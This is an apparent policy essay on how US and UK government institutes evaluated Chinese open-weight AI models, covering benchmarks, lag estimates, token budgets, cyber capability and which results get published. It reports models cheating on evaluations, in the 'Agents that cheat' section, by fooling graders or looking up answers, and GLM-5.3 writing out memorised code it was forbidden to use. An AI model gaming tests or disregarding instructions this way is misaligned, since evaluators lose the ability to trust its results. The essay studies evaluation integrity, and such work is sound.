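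Memorisation certainly happens. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. In separate tests, the model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Cutting off the internet doesn't solve the problem, because the code is stored in the model's weights.

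But Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. If American models have also memorised public code, memorisation raises both sides' scores. It then hides part of the gap only if it raises the Chinese models' scores more, which nobody has shown.

V4 Pro's biggest deficit is on CTF-Archive, a public test, which is another difficulty for this explanation. Some press coverage counted CTF-Archive among CAISI's secret tests, but CAISI calls it public in the July report, and in May it listed only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as held out.

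GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, has almost the same profile as V4 Pro. The two scored 73% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% and 44% on PortBench, and their scores on CTF-Archive and FrontierScience were identical. If V4 Pro's pattern were a sign of training on public tests, OpenAI's model would be suspect too. More likely, both are middling by the standards of April 2026, and middling models do nearly as well as the best on tests that have become easy.

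Several of these tests had become very easy. All four models in the table average between 85% and 92% on the six benchmarks with small gaps. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so GPT-5.5's 3-point lead amounts to about one problem. Scores near the top also make differences look smaller than they are. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model scoring 96% gets 24 questions right for each one it misses, compared with 9 for a model scoring 90%. A suite made only of such tests would produce a short estimated lag with a very wide margin of error, because almost any recent model would look about equal to almost any other.

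Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show how fast a test can become too easy and how much harder a new version can be. The model scored 88.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation, though. V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified even though there was still room for higher scores, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview later scored 90%. The kind of task seems to matter as well as its difficulty. V4 Pro could fix a reported bug in an existing project nearly as reliably as GPT-5.5, but was much worse at rebuilding a whole tool in a new language.

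PortBench also changes the ranking of the American models, so it isn't simply a test that Chinese models fail. In July, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but lost to it on PortBench, 61% to 78%. Each company could therefore cite a CAISI score to advertise its model as the better coder.

### What an advance commitment rules out

CAISI answers the charge that it picked favourable tests by saying it committed to the suite in advance. DeepSeek could leave out of its technical report any tests on which V4 Pro did badly. CAISI has the stronger case, because it reported tests on which V4 Pro tied as well as those on which it lost badly, while a company launching a product has a strong incentive to report selectively.

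Committing to tests in advance prevents an evaluator from running thirty tests on a new model and publishing only the nine worst results, but the evaluator can still choose tests on which the developer's earlier models did poorly. CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in cyber and software engineering, so a suite heavy in those fields was likely to show a large gap.

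Such a suite makes sense because cyber risk is part of CAISI's first duty and the best models still differ on long technical tasks. The case for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. An office concerned with hacking and weapons has no obvious reason to give one set of abstract puzzles a fifth of the total, as much as all its cyber tests combined. That weighting might suit an evaluator measuring general intelligence, but then the result shouldn't be read as a measure of national security risk.

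The commitment would also be more credible if outsiders could check it. Before a model comes out, CAISI could publish the list of benchmarks and their weights, together with a cryptographic hash of the private tasks. The hash, a short fingerprint of a file, would reveal any later change to the tasks without disclosing them.

### Four Chinese models and a changing suite

The V4 Pro report is one of a series. In an earlier one, on Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), CAISI used eight benchmarks in four domains and gave no lag in months. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. This was a little ungenerous, because although Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 51% to V3.1's 37% on CVE-Bench, another cyber test.

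Kimi's earlier results showed the same pattern as V4 Pro's. Kimi was less than a point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and had the highest score on SMT 2025, but it was 34 points behind GPT-5 on Cybench. CAISI had not yet used CTF-Archive, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 in its published comparisons, so those three tests can't explain the wide gap in cyber.

| Chinese model | CAISI's published tests | American model of similar ability | Implied lag |
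|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 8 in 4 domains | None named | None given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9 in 5 domains | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 9 in 4 domains | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | 2, plus older tests | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |

CAISI changed its benchmark suite between April and June, the period in which the table shows China gaining two months on the United States. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only abstract-reasoning benchmark, without giving a reason, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working exploits. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4 Pro. It scored 7 points higher on CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro's score was an estimate, but no more than about 2 points higher on any other benchmark, and slightly lower on PortBench.

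A rough calculation separates the effect of the new model from that of the new benchmark suite. It weights the domains equally and averages GPT-5.5's lead in the published scores at each step.

| Comparison | GPT-5.5's average lead |
|---|---|
| V4 Pro on the May suite | 19.9 points |
| V4 Pro without ARC-AGI-2 | 16.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 on the same eight benchmarks | 14.4 points |
| GLM-5.2 with ExploitBench added | 12.9 points |

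The lead shrank by 7 percentage points, and only about 2 of them came from GLM-5.2 outscoring V4 Pro on the tests they shared. Because this calculation is in percentage points and leaves out the older benchmarks in CAISI's charts, it can't show how many of the two months were real. GLM-5.2 might also have done much better than V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, in which case the old suite would have shown progress too. Still, comparing models within a single CAISI chart, where all the abilities come from one fit, is a more reliable way to judge whether China is catching up than comparing headlines from different reports.

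Both changes made the Chinese model look closer to the frontier, and that matters more than their size in judging whether the evaluation was promotional. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An office intent on helping American exporters would have had no reason to do this.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Silicon Valley's excitement over a free model that could match models like Opus 4.8 at agentic work. CAISI rejected Z.ai's claim, reporting that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6 at 60%. The gap is hard to dispute, although it comes from a single benchmark that nobody outside CAISI can inspect.

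GLM-5.2 was 31 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, a far bigger deficit than in science or mathematics, yet it was only four months behind in cyber, against six overall. The lag was short because American models were improving quickly. Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the challenges in February and GPT-5.5 solved 71% in April, so a large gap in cyber scores could open within a couple of months. In a slower field, a four-month lag might mean a gap of only a few points.

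By NIST's account, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited the gains to further training. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, was about cyber capabilities, so it doesn't extend the series of overall lag estimates. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, quote the assessment's main finding, that GLM-5.3 was the "most cyber-capable" open-weight model. They also judged it strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had been a few months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the company had no interest in playing down GLM-5.3 on this point because it was warning about the danger.

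### What other evaluators found

Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tests. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 from February 2026, the same match CAISI found. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, it performed only like Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI therefore measured a lag of four or seven months for the same model in the same domain, depending on the length of the task, and it published both figures. It also found that the gap was narrowing, since it had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

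The research group Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into its own index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) from March and GPT-5.5 (162) from April. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Barry concludes that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

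Epoch and CAISI count the lag from different dates, which helps explain why Epoch reports six to seven months and CAISI four. Epoch counted back from its publication in October, while CAISI's comparisons for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 count back from about when each Chinese model was released. If counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, Epoch's lag is four to five months, close to what CAISI and UK AISI found for GLM-5.2. Epoch's method is reasonable for someone asking what an attacker can download today, and CAISI's for someone asking how quickly Chinese developers catch up, but headlines that give the lag in months rarely make clear which of the two was measured.

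The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures general ability with a very different mix of tests. Its *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 points on an index of nine tests, ranking it eighth of the 181 models in its class. The tests cover areas such as office work, banking customer service, scientific programming and long documents. None is devoted to cyber, and only GPQA-Diamond also appears in the main suite of CAISI's July report. The ranking can't be converted into a lag in months, but it puts a Chinese model near the top on a mix of tests that CAISI had no part in choosing.

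The American lead also depends on which American models count. Every lag given in months compares Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. Among open-weight models, Chinese models were ahead. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index in October. A foreign ministry that insists on running a model on its own servers cannot use the closed American models, and among those it can use, the United States is behind.

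## The joint British and American test of Kimi K3: when a dangerous capability is a selling point

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, was probably the best open-weight model of that summer. Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of one skill, carrying out cyberattacks. They found K3 far behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously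 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The British and American evaluators used two tests. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of a flaw and the code that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Software checks its progress against 16 milestones. The last is full control, which means the attacker can run any code on the target. Partial progress counts, so a model can get a respectable score without reaching full control.

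The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, each starting with access to the network and limited to 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
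|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Whole network attack completed | 1 of 10 attempts | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was deliberately built with a way in and had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the job.

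There were also only ten attempts, and one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The zero on ExploitBench is more informative. If the 41 flaws are typical of their kind, K3's true rate of full control is probably below 7%, far below the American average of 49%.

Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in that average are unnamed. This is a serious omission because American models differ enormously on this test. In May, Lee and Brumley reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale, gained full control using 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight public models they tested, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not gain full control using any of the flaws in the main test. An average of 20 therefore suggests that UK AISI and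 CAISI compared K3 with models at about the level of Mythos Preview or above. If they had used GPT-5.5 and the May set-up, they might have reported a tie at zero on the top milestone. The institutes were careful to write "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", but readers who shorten this to "American AI" will be misled.

### The same score as a warning and an advertisement

An exporter would like home models to score high on useful skills and low on misuse, and rival models to do the opposite. Cyber ability is both a useful skill and a means of misuse, and UK AISI calls it dual use, a security problem that could also greatly improve defence. Security teams, for example, turn a flaw into an attack to find out whether a bug report is serious. The 76% score is therefore a good reason for a bank to prefer that model for checking its own software, and for a security official to worry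 about it.

So it isn't obvious whether a promoter would want a cyber score to be higher or lower. A high score for a home model can win customers, but it can also prompt regulation. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. While such controls last, a reputation for danger reduces the seller's foreign sales.

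A rival's score is just as ambiguous, because both low and high scores can be politically useful. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated DeepSeek's low cyber results as proof of American leadership. Much of CAISI's cyber testing had measured hacking ability, so he was in effect recommending American models partly because they were better at hacking. On 17 July 2026, David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, responded to strong early results from K3, a Chinese model, by warning that the United States could lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents the warning as part of his case for a hands-off approach to regulation.

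The joint assessment of K3 suits American exporters because it describes a Chinese product that is less capable and has weaker safeguards. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took up the assessment's warning in an August letter to Lutnick. He quoted the finding on safeguards, left out the low scores, and asked what the department would do to prevent cyber incidents involving Chinese models.

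K3's single completed attack on the network can be read in two very different ways. A seller could say that the best American model is seven times as reliable. A safety evaluator cares more that K3 can do it at all, because an attacker may try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 88% in twenty. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $46 for GLM-5.2. At that price, twenty attempts would cost less than $1,000. These odds overstate the attacker's chances, since a real company might notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out. But the institutes concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once somebody gives it access and tells it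 to.

The two readings also require different comparisons. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their filters off, as CAISI had in its capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report. But a criminal who subscribes to an American model gets it with the filters on, and it may refuse to help. The gap between 32% and 76% therefore doesn't measure the difference between that subscription and a downloaded K3. K3 could be the better tool for that criminal, and the published scores don't rule that out.

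Anthropic's filters may help explain why K3 is so much weaker in cyber than in general work. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that those outputs would contain little advanced hacking, because the filters block requests for it. This is reasonable, but the joint test was not designed to check it, and Moonshot may instead have focused on other capabilities.

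### How effort changes a score

Both readings assume that the evaluators found out what each model could do. Whether they did depends on elicitation, and recent work by UK AISI shows that the token budget alone can have a very large effect.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security firm Irregular, that let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the institute's private cyber tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Each run cost only about $10 on average, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

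In UK AISI's later work, *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. If the institutes had capped the K3 test at 20 million, K3 and its American rivals would probably have failed every attempt. An official might then have wrongly concluded from accurate figures that no model could yet take over a corporate network.

A false gap between countries could arise in the same way. UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Using the smaller budget, the institute had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months. If an evaluator tested a Chinese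 model on the small budget and an identical American model on the large one, the Chinese model would look more than a year behind, which is longer than any lag CAISI and UK AISI have reported for Chinese models in 2026. Nobody has shown that either institute did this, and UK AISI applied the same token limits to open and closed models.

Even when models get equal token budgets, the size of the budget affects the comparison. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a tight limit makes a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is. On this point, the safety evaluator and the exporter of the strongest model both want a generous limit. Extra tokens also help more in some subjects than in others. Models soon stopped improving on HealthBench, a medical test, perhaps because they get little feedback there on whether they are right. McFadyen, Jorgensen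 and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the research paper behind some of these findings. They warn that a low score on one tight budget may reflect the set-up and not the model.

The token limit could have held K3 back if it writes more than its rivals at each step. One way to check is to plot steps completed against tokens used and see whether the line is still rising at the end. UK AISI published such curves for GLM-5.2 but gave only an average for K3 in the joint assessment. It also acknowledged that a model might stall on the network because of poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The token limit seems to have mattered less for comparisons on UK AISI's shorter tasks, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same American models at 50 million tokens per task as at 2.5 million.

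The number of attempts works more simply. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try scores 20% if it gets one try and 67% if it gets five. Lee and Brumley count the best of three tries on ExploitBench, and UK AISI allows five on its shorter tasks. Both rules are valid, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is not very informative.

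Tools and prompts are harder to equalise. Lee and Brumley ran their models a second time with automatic reminders, for example to submit whatever they had or to keep going when they stopped early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate level of ExploitBench on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because faults in the connection to Google's service cut short about three times as many runs. When GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it reached that level on 20 flaws at a fifth of the cost and gained full control through one of them.

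An evaluator that has tuned its tools on American models may unintentionally underestimate a Chinese one. UK AISI says its own set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The institute gives no measurement to support "slightly".

Evaluators can also mistake refusals for inability. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, so UK AISI asked again until it complied. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated the model's capability and its potential for misuse. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI's earlier review of 6,390 test transcripts, identified refusals and faulty tool use as problems with the quality of results.

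Differences in effort are unlikely to explain all of K3's deficit. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, reminders and better tools changed the number of flaws a model exploited to gain full control by at most two, while the gap between K3 and the American average is 20. They had much larger effects at the intermediate levels, so some of the 44-point difference in overall score could come from the set-up. K3 almost certainly trails the best American models at building complete attacks, but the size of the gap is less certain.

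### Agents that cheat

Elicitation mostly explains why a score may be too low, but scores can also be too high, because models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. CAISI searched its old test logs for such cases and published what it found. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* counts a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Some models looked up the answers online, while others satisfied the automatic grader without solving the problem.

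The clearest case was CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, models crashed the server by a cruder method and the grader gave them credit. On Cybench, the hacking test on which CAISI had compared Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up answers and 0.2% for tricking the grader. An error of five points would hardly affect the comparison between K3 and the American average on ExploitBench, but it would matter a good deal for the eight-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.2.

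Since then the problem has become more common, or evaluators have become better at noticing it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published two days before the K3 results, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, and the institute suspects that the rate depends on how each developer trains its models. Cheating can therefore inflate one company's scores more than another's. UK AISI says that cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by METR, an independent evaluator in the US.

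Reviewers must decide which successes to disallow, and promotional motives could influence those decisions. If they read a Chinese model's logs closely and skim an American model's, they will disallow more of the Chinese model's successes, even on the same test. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated them. CAISI has rewritten ambiguous rules and uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious logs for people to check.

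CAISI also recommends that evaluators share transcripts and settings, and it gives an unflattering example from its own work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its staff, while reading other evaluators' transcripts, noticed that they had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when others had not. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It would probably not have published this if it cared only about favourable headlines.

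### Evidence of bias, and the case for testing together

No public evidence shows that anyone at CAISI or UK AISI changed a cyber score, or held back effort, to help American companies sell. But the record contains weaknesses that a promoter could exploit, such as the unnamed American models and UK AISI's admission that it probably underrates open-weight models. Any link between these weaknesses and promotion is an inference.

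An even weaker hint comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, which lists "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" separately from the national security evaluations that CAISI coordinates with other agencies. A rapid test leaves less time for elicitation, so the label could mean that Chinese models get less effort. But CAISI could equally be hurrying for a good safety reason, to publish before too many people have downloaded the model.

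Even the decision to switch off the filters doesn't establish a motive. It raised the American models' scores, which a seller of security tools might want, but it also showed how dangerous those models could be, which a seller worried about export controls would not want. A safety evaluator with nothing to sell would also have switched the filters off.

The best reply to suspicion about the K3 result is that CAISI produced it jointly with Britain's institute. The British institute has its own reasons for testing, but selling American models is not one of them, and it could have refused to endorse a slanted comparison. It also designed the simulated network. When it tested GLM-5.2 separately on its own shorter tasks, it found the same four-month lag as CAISI.

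ExploitBench further reduces the scope for bias. Its code is public, and software rather than an AI judge awards the marks. In Lee and Brumley's main test, 429 submissions used a shortcut that the designers had anticipated, and none earned credit. Their results are consistent with the joint assessment. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, got no further there than triggering the flaws, far short of Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley published two months before K3 existed, and neither government helped choose the flaws.

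This is a strong reply to the charge that the institutes invented the gap, but joint testing doesn't remove every source of error. Two institutes that use the same set-up also share its mistakes, so the result is closer to one measurement than two. Earlier international exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", and UK AISI repeated this warning when it led the cyber part of a multi-country trial in 2025.

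Outsiders can also check only half of the comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can now download K3 and run ExploitBench on it. They can't repeat the test on the American models, because they don't know which ones were used and couldn't switch off the filters if they did. The institutes didn't say how many attempts each model had at each flaw, or how long an attempt could last. Naming the models and publishing those two limits would give an attacker very little help, and would let other researchers judge whether the comparison was fair to K3.

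Before the joint assessment, UK AISI said it would run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 once Moonshot released the weights. Those tests would include the broader set of tasks that K3 was not given in July. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, but UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, whose entries run to late October, lists no such evaluation.

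## Which test results the US government publishes

CAISI has evaluated many more models than it has reported on. On 5 May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website, but a copy survives in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had published three evaluation reports since its renaming in June 2025, all on Chinese models. Even if all three are accurate, they could give a foreign buyer a false picture, depending on what CAISI found in the evaluations it did not publish.

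### Six reports on Chinese models

By December 2026 NIST listed six such reports.

| Published | Chinese model | Main subjects | Results on political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, adoption | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | No |
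| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Cyber | No |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | No |

The list has no report devoted to an American model since the renaming. The closest item is a 2025 notice about CAISI's collaboration with leading American developers.

The office worked differently in late 2024, when, as the US AI Safety Institute, it published joint evaluations of American models with its British counterpart. According to the EA Crux Project, the first was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. NIST describes this joint work as "pre-deployment", meaning the two governments tested the model before it went on sale.

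The later reports include American models for reference, and some of the scores are informative. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38%, against 21% for the Chinese model. Those figures show that the American models are more dangerous for hacking with their filters off. But CAISI chose the tests to see how a Chinese model compared, and it has not published a report dedicated to finding an American model's flaws.

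The centre is more even-handed when it publishes methods. It is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much better a person can do something with a model than without it. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. Evaluators can apply such tools to models from any country, but buyers can't learn from the tool itself how a particular product performed.

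Results on Chinese models have also been delayed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recounts that the office tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. So a result may go unpublished only because officials haven't decided how to handle it.

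### April to September 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as CAISI's director. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says this happened once officials realised where he had worked. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Neither account says the reason was that a recent Anthropic employee would oversee tests of Anthropic and its rivals, though that could be a reasonable objection. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, succeeded him.

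The 5 May announcement mainly covered new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may veto publication. The Commerce Department removed the announcement later in May without explanation.

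On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

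A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

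Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, during the pause. Within days, intelligence leaders from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported the same day that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling them. CAISI published the assessment on 17 July, the first visible sign that the pause was over, at least for Chinese models.

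Without the leak to the Journal, nobody could have detected the pause from CAISI's output. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports came out 77 days apart, and the two earlier gaps were 73 and 140 days. CAISI had also published no evaluations of American models for over a year, so a pause in those would not have been visible either.

News of Fall's resignation came on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department told MeriTalk that he was stepping down, but a later letter from Congress cites public reporting that the White House had pushed him out, as it had Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still published two more reports that summer, on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But a director whom the White House can remove within days would find it hard to insist on releasing an awkward result.

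The report on Kimi K2 Thinking was the last to include findings on political content. The V4 Pro report had none, and it came out a month before the executive order, so the June pause cannot explain their absence. CAISI may have stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results.

Either way, claims about Chinese models are harder to check. The Just Security essay says that, according to CAISI, each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's last published scores don't show that. Kimi K2 Thinking was less censored in English than DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model several months older, and about as censored in Chinese. The claim may be true of models released since, but CAISI has published no scores for them.

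### The case for keeping results secret

The pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal story. The White House statement that Gizmodo quotes gives no reason for the pause, but this concern would be a serious reason. An evaluator that has spent weeks testing a model with its safeguards off may know which attack techniques the model handles best, or which phrasing gets past its refusals. Publishing those details before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers.

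Keeping results secret could also help CAISI continue testing. Its agreements are voluntary, and a company that lends it an unreleased model could stop doing so if published results embarrassed the company. CAISI can download Chinese models, so it doesn't need their developers to lend them. This difference alone might lead CAISI to publish results only for Chinese models, even if it gave no thought to exports.

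Another innocent explanation for the difference is that anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders can't test a closed American model with its filters off. Keeping quiet about GLM-5.2 would hide little from a capable attacker, while a published warning helps companies that are thinking of installing it. For a closed model, a government report on such a test would tell attackers something new.

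These arguments support withholding methods, and sometimes delaying a report, but they are weaker as reasons for publishing nothing. Security researchers routinely report a flaw to the manufacturer, wait for a fix and then publish. CAISI could do the same, or could state that it had tested a model and found serious problems without describing them. CAISI also doesn't seem to regard headline scores as too sensitive to publish. It published Mythos Preview's score on building exploits only about five weeks after the Journal reported the pause. Six days later, in their joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed models had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. They didn't name the models or give a reason for leaving the names out, so a buyer can learn from the report that such models are on sale, but not which ones they are.

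Executive Order 14409 moves some testing to agencies with less to gain from AI exports. The NSA has no consortia to promote, so the classified process should be less affected by the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. But the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, and foreign customers are unlikely to see them. It is also unclear whether all three agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

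Another way to separate the two jobs, which some members of Congress have considered, is to move CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Transformer reports that they worry Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth clashes with CAISI's mission of ensuring safety. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill, would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. A move could remove the commercial motive for withholding results, but a defence or intelligence department might well publish even less.

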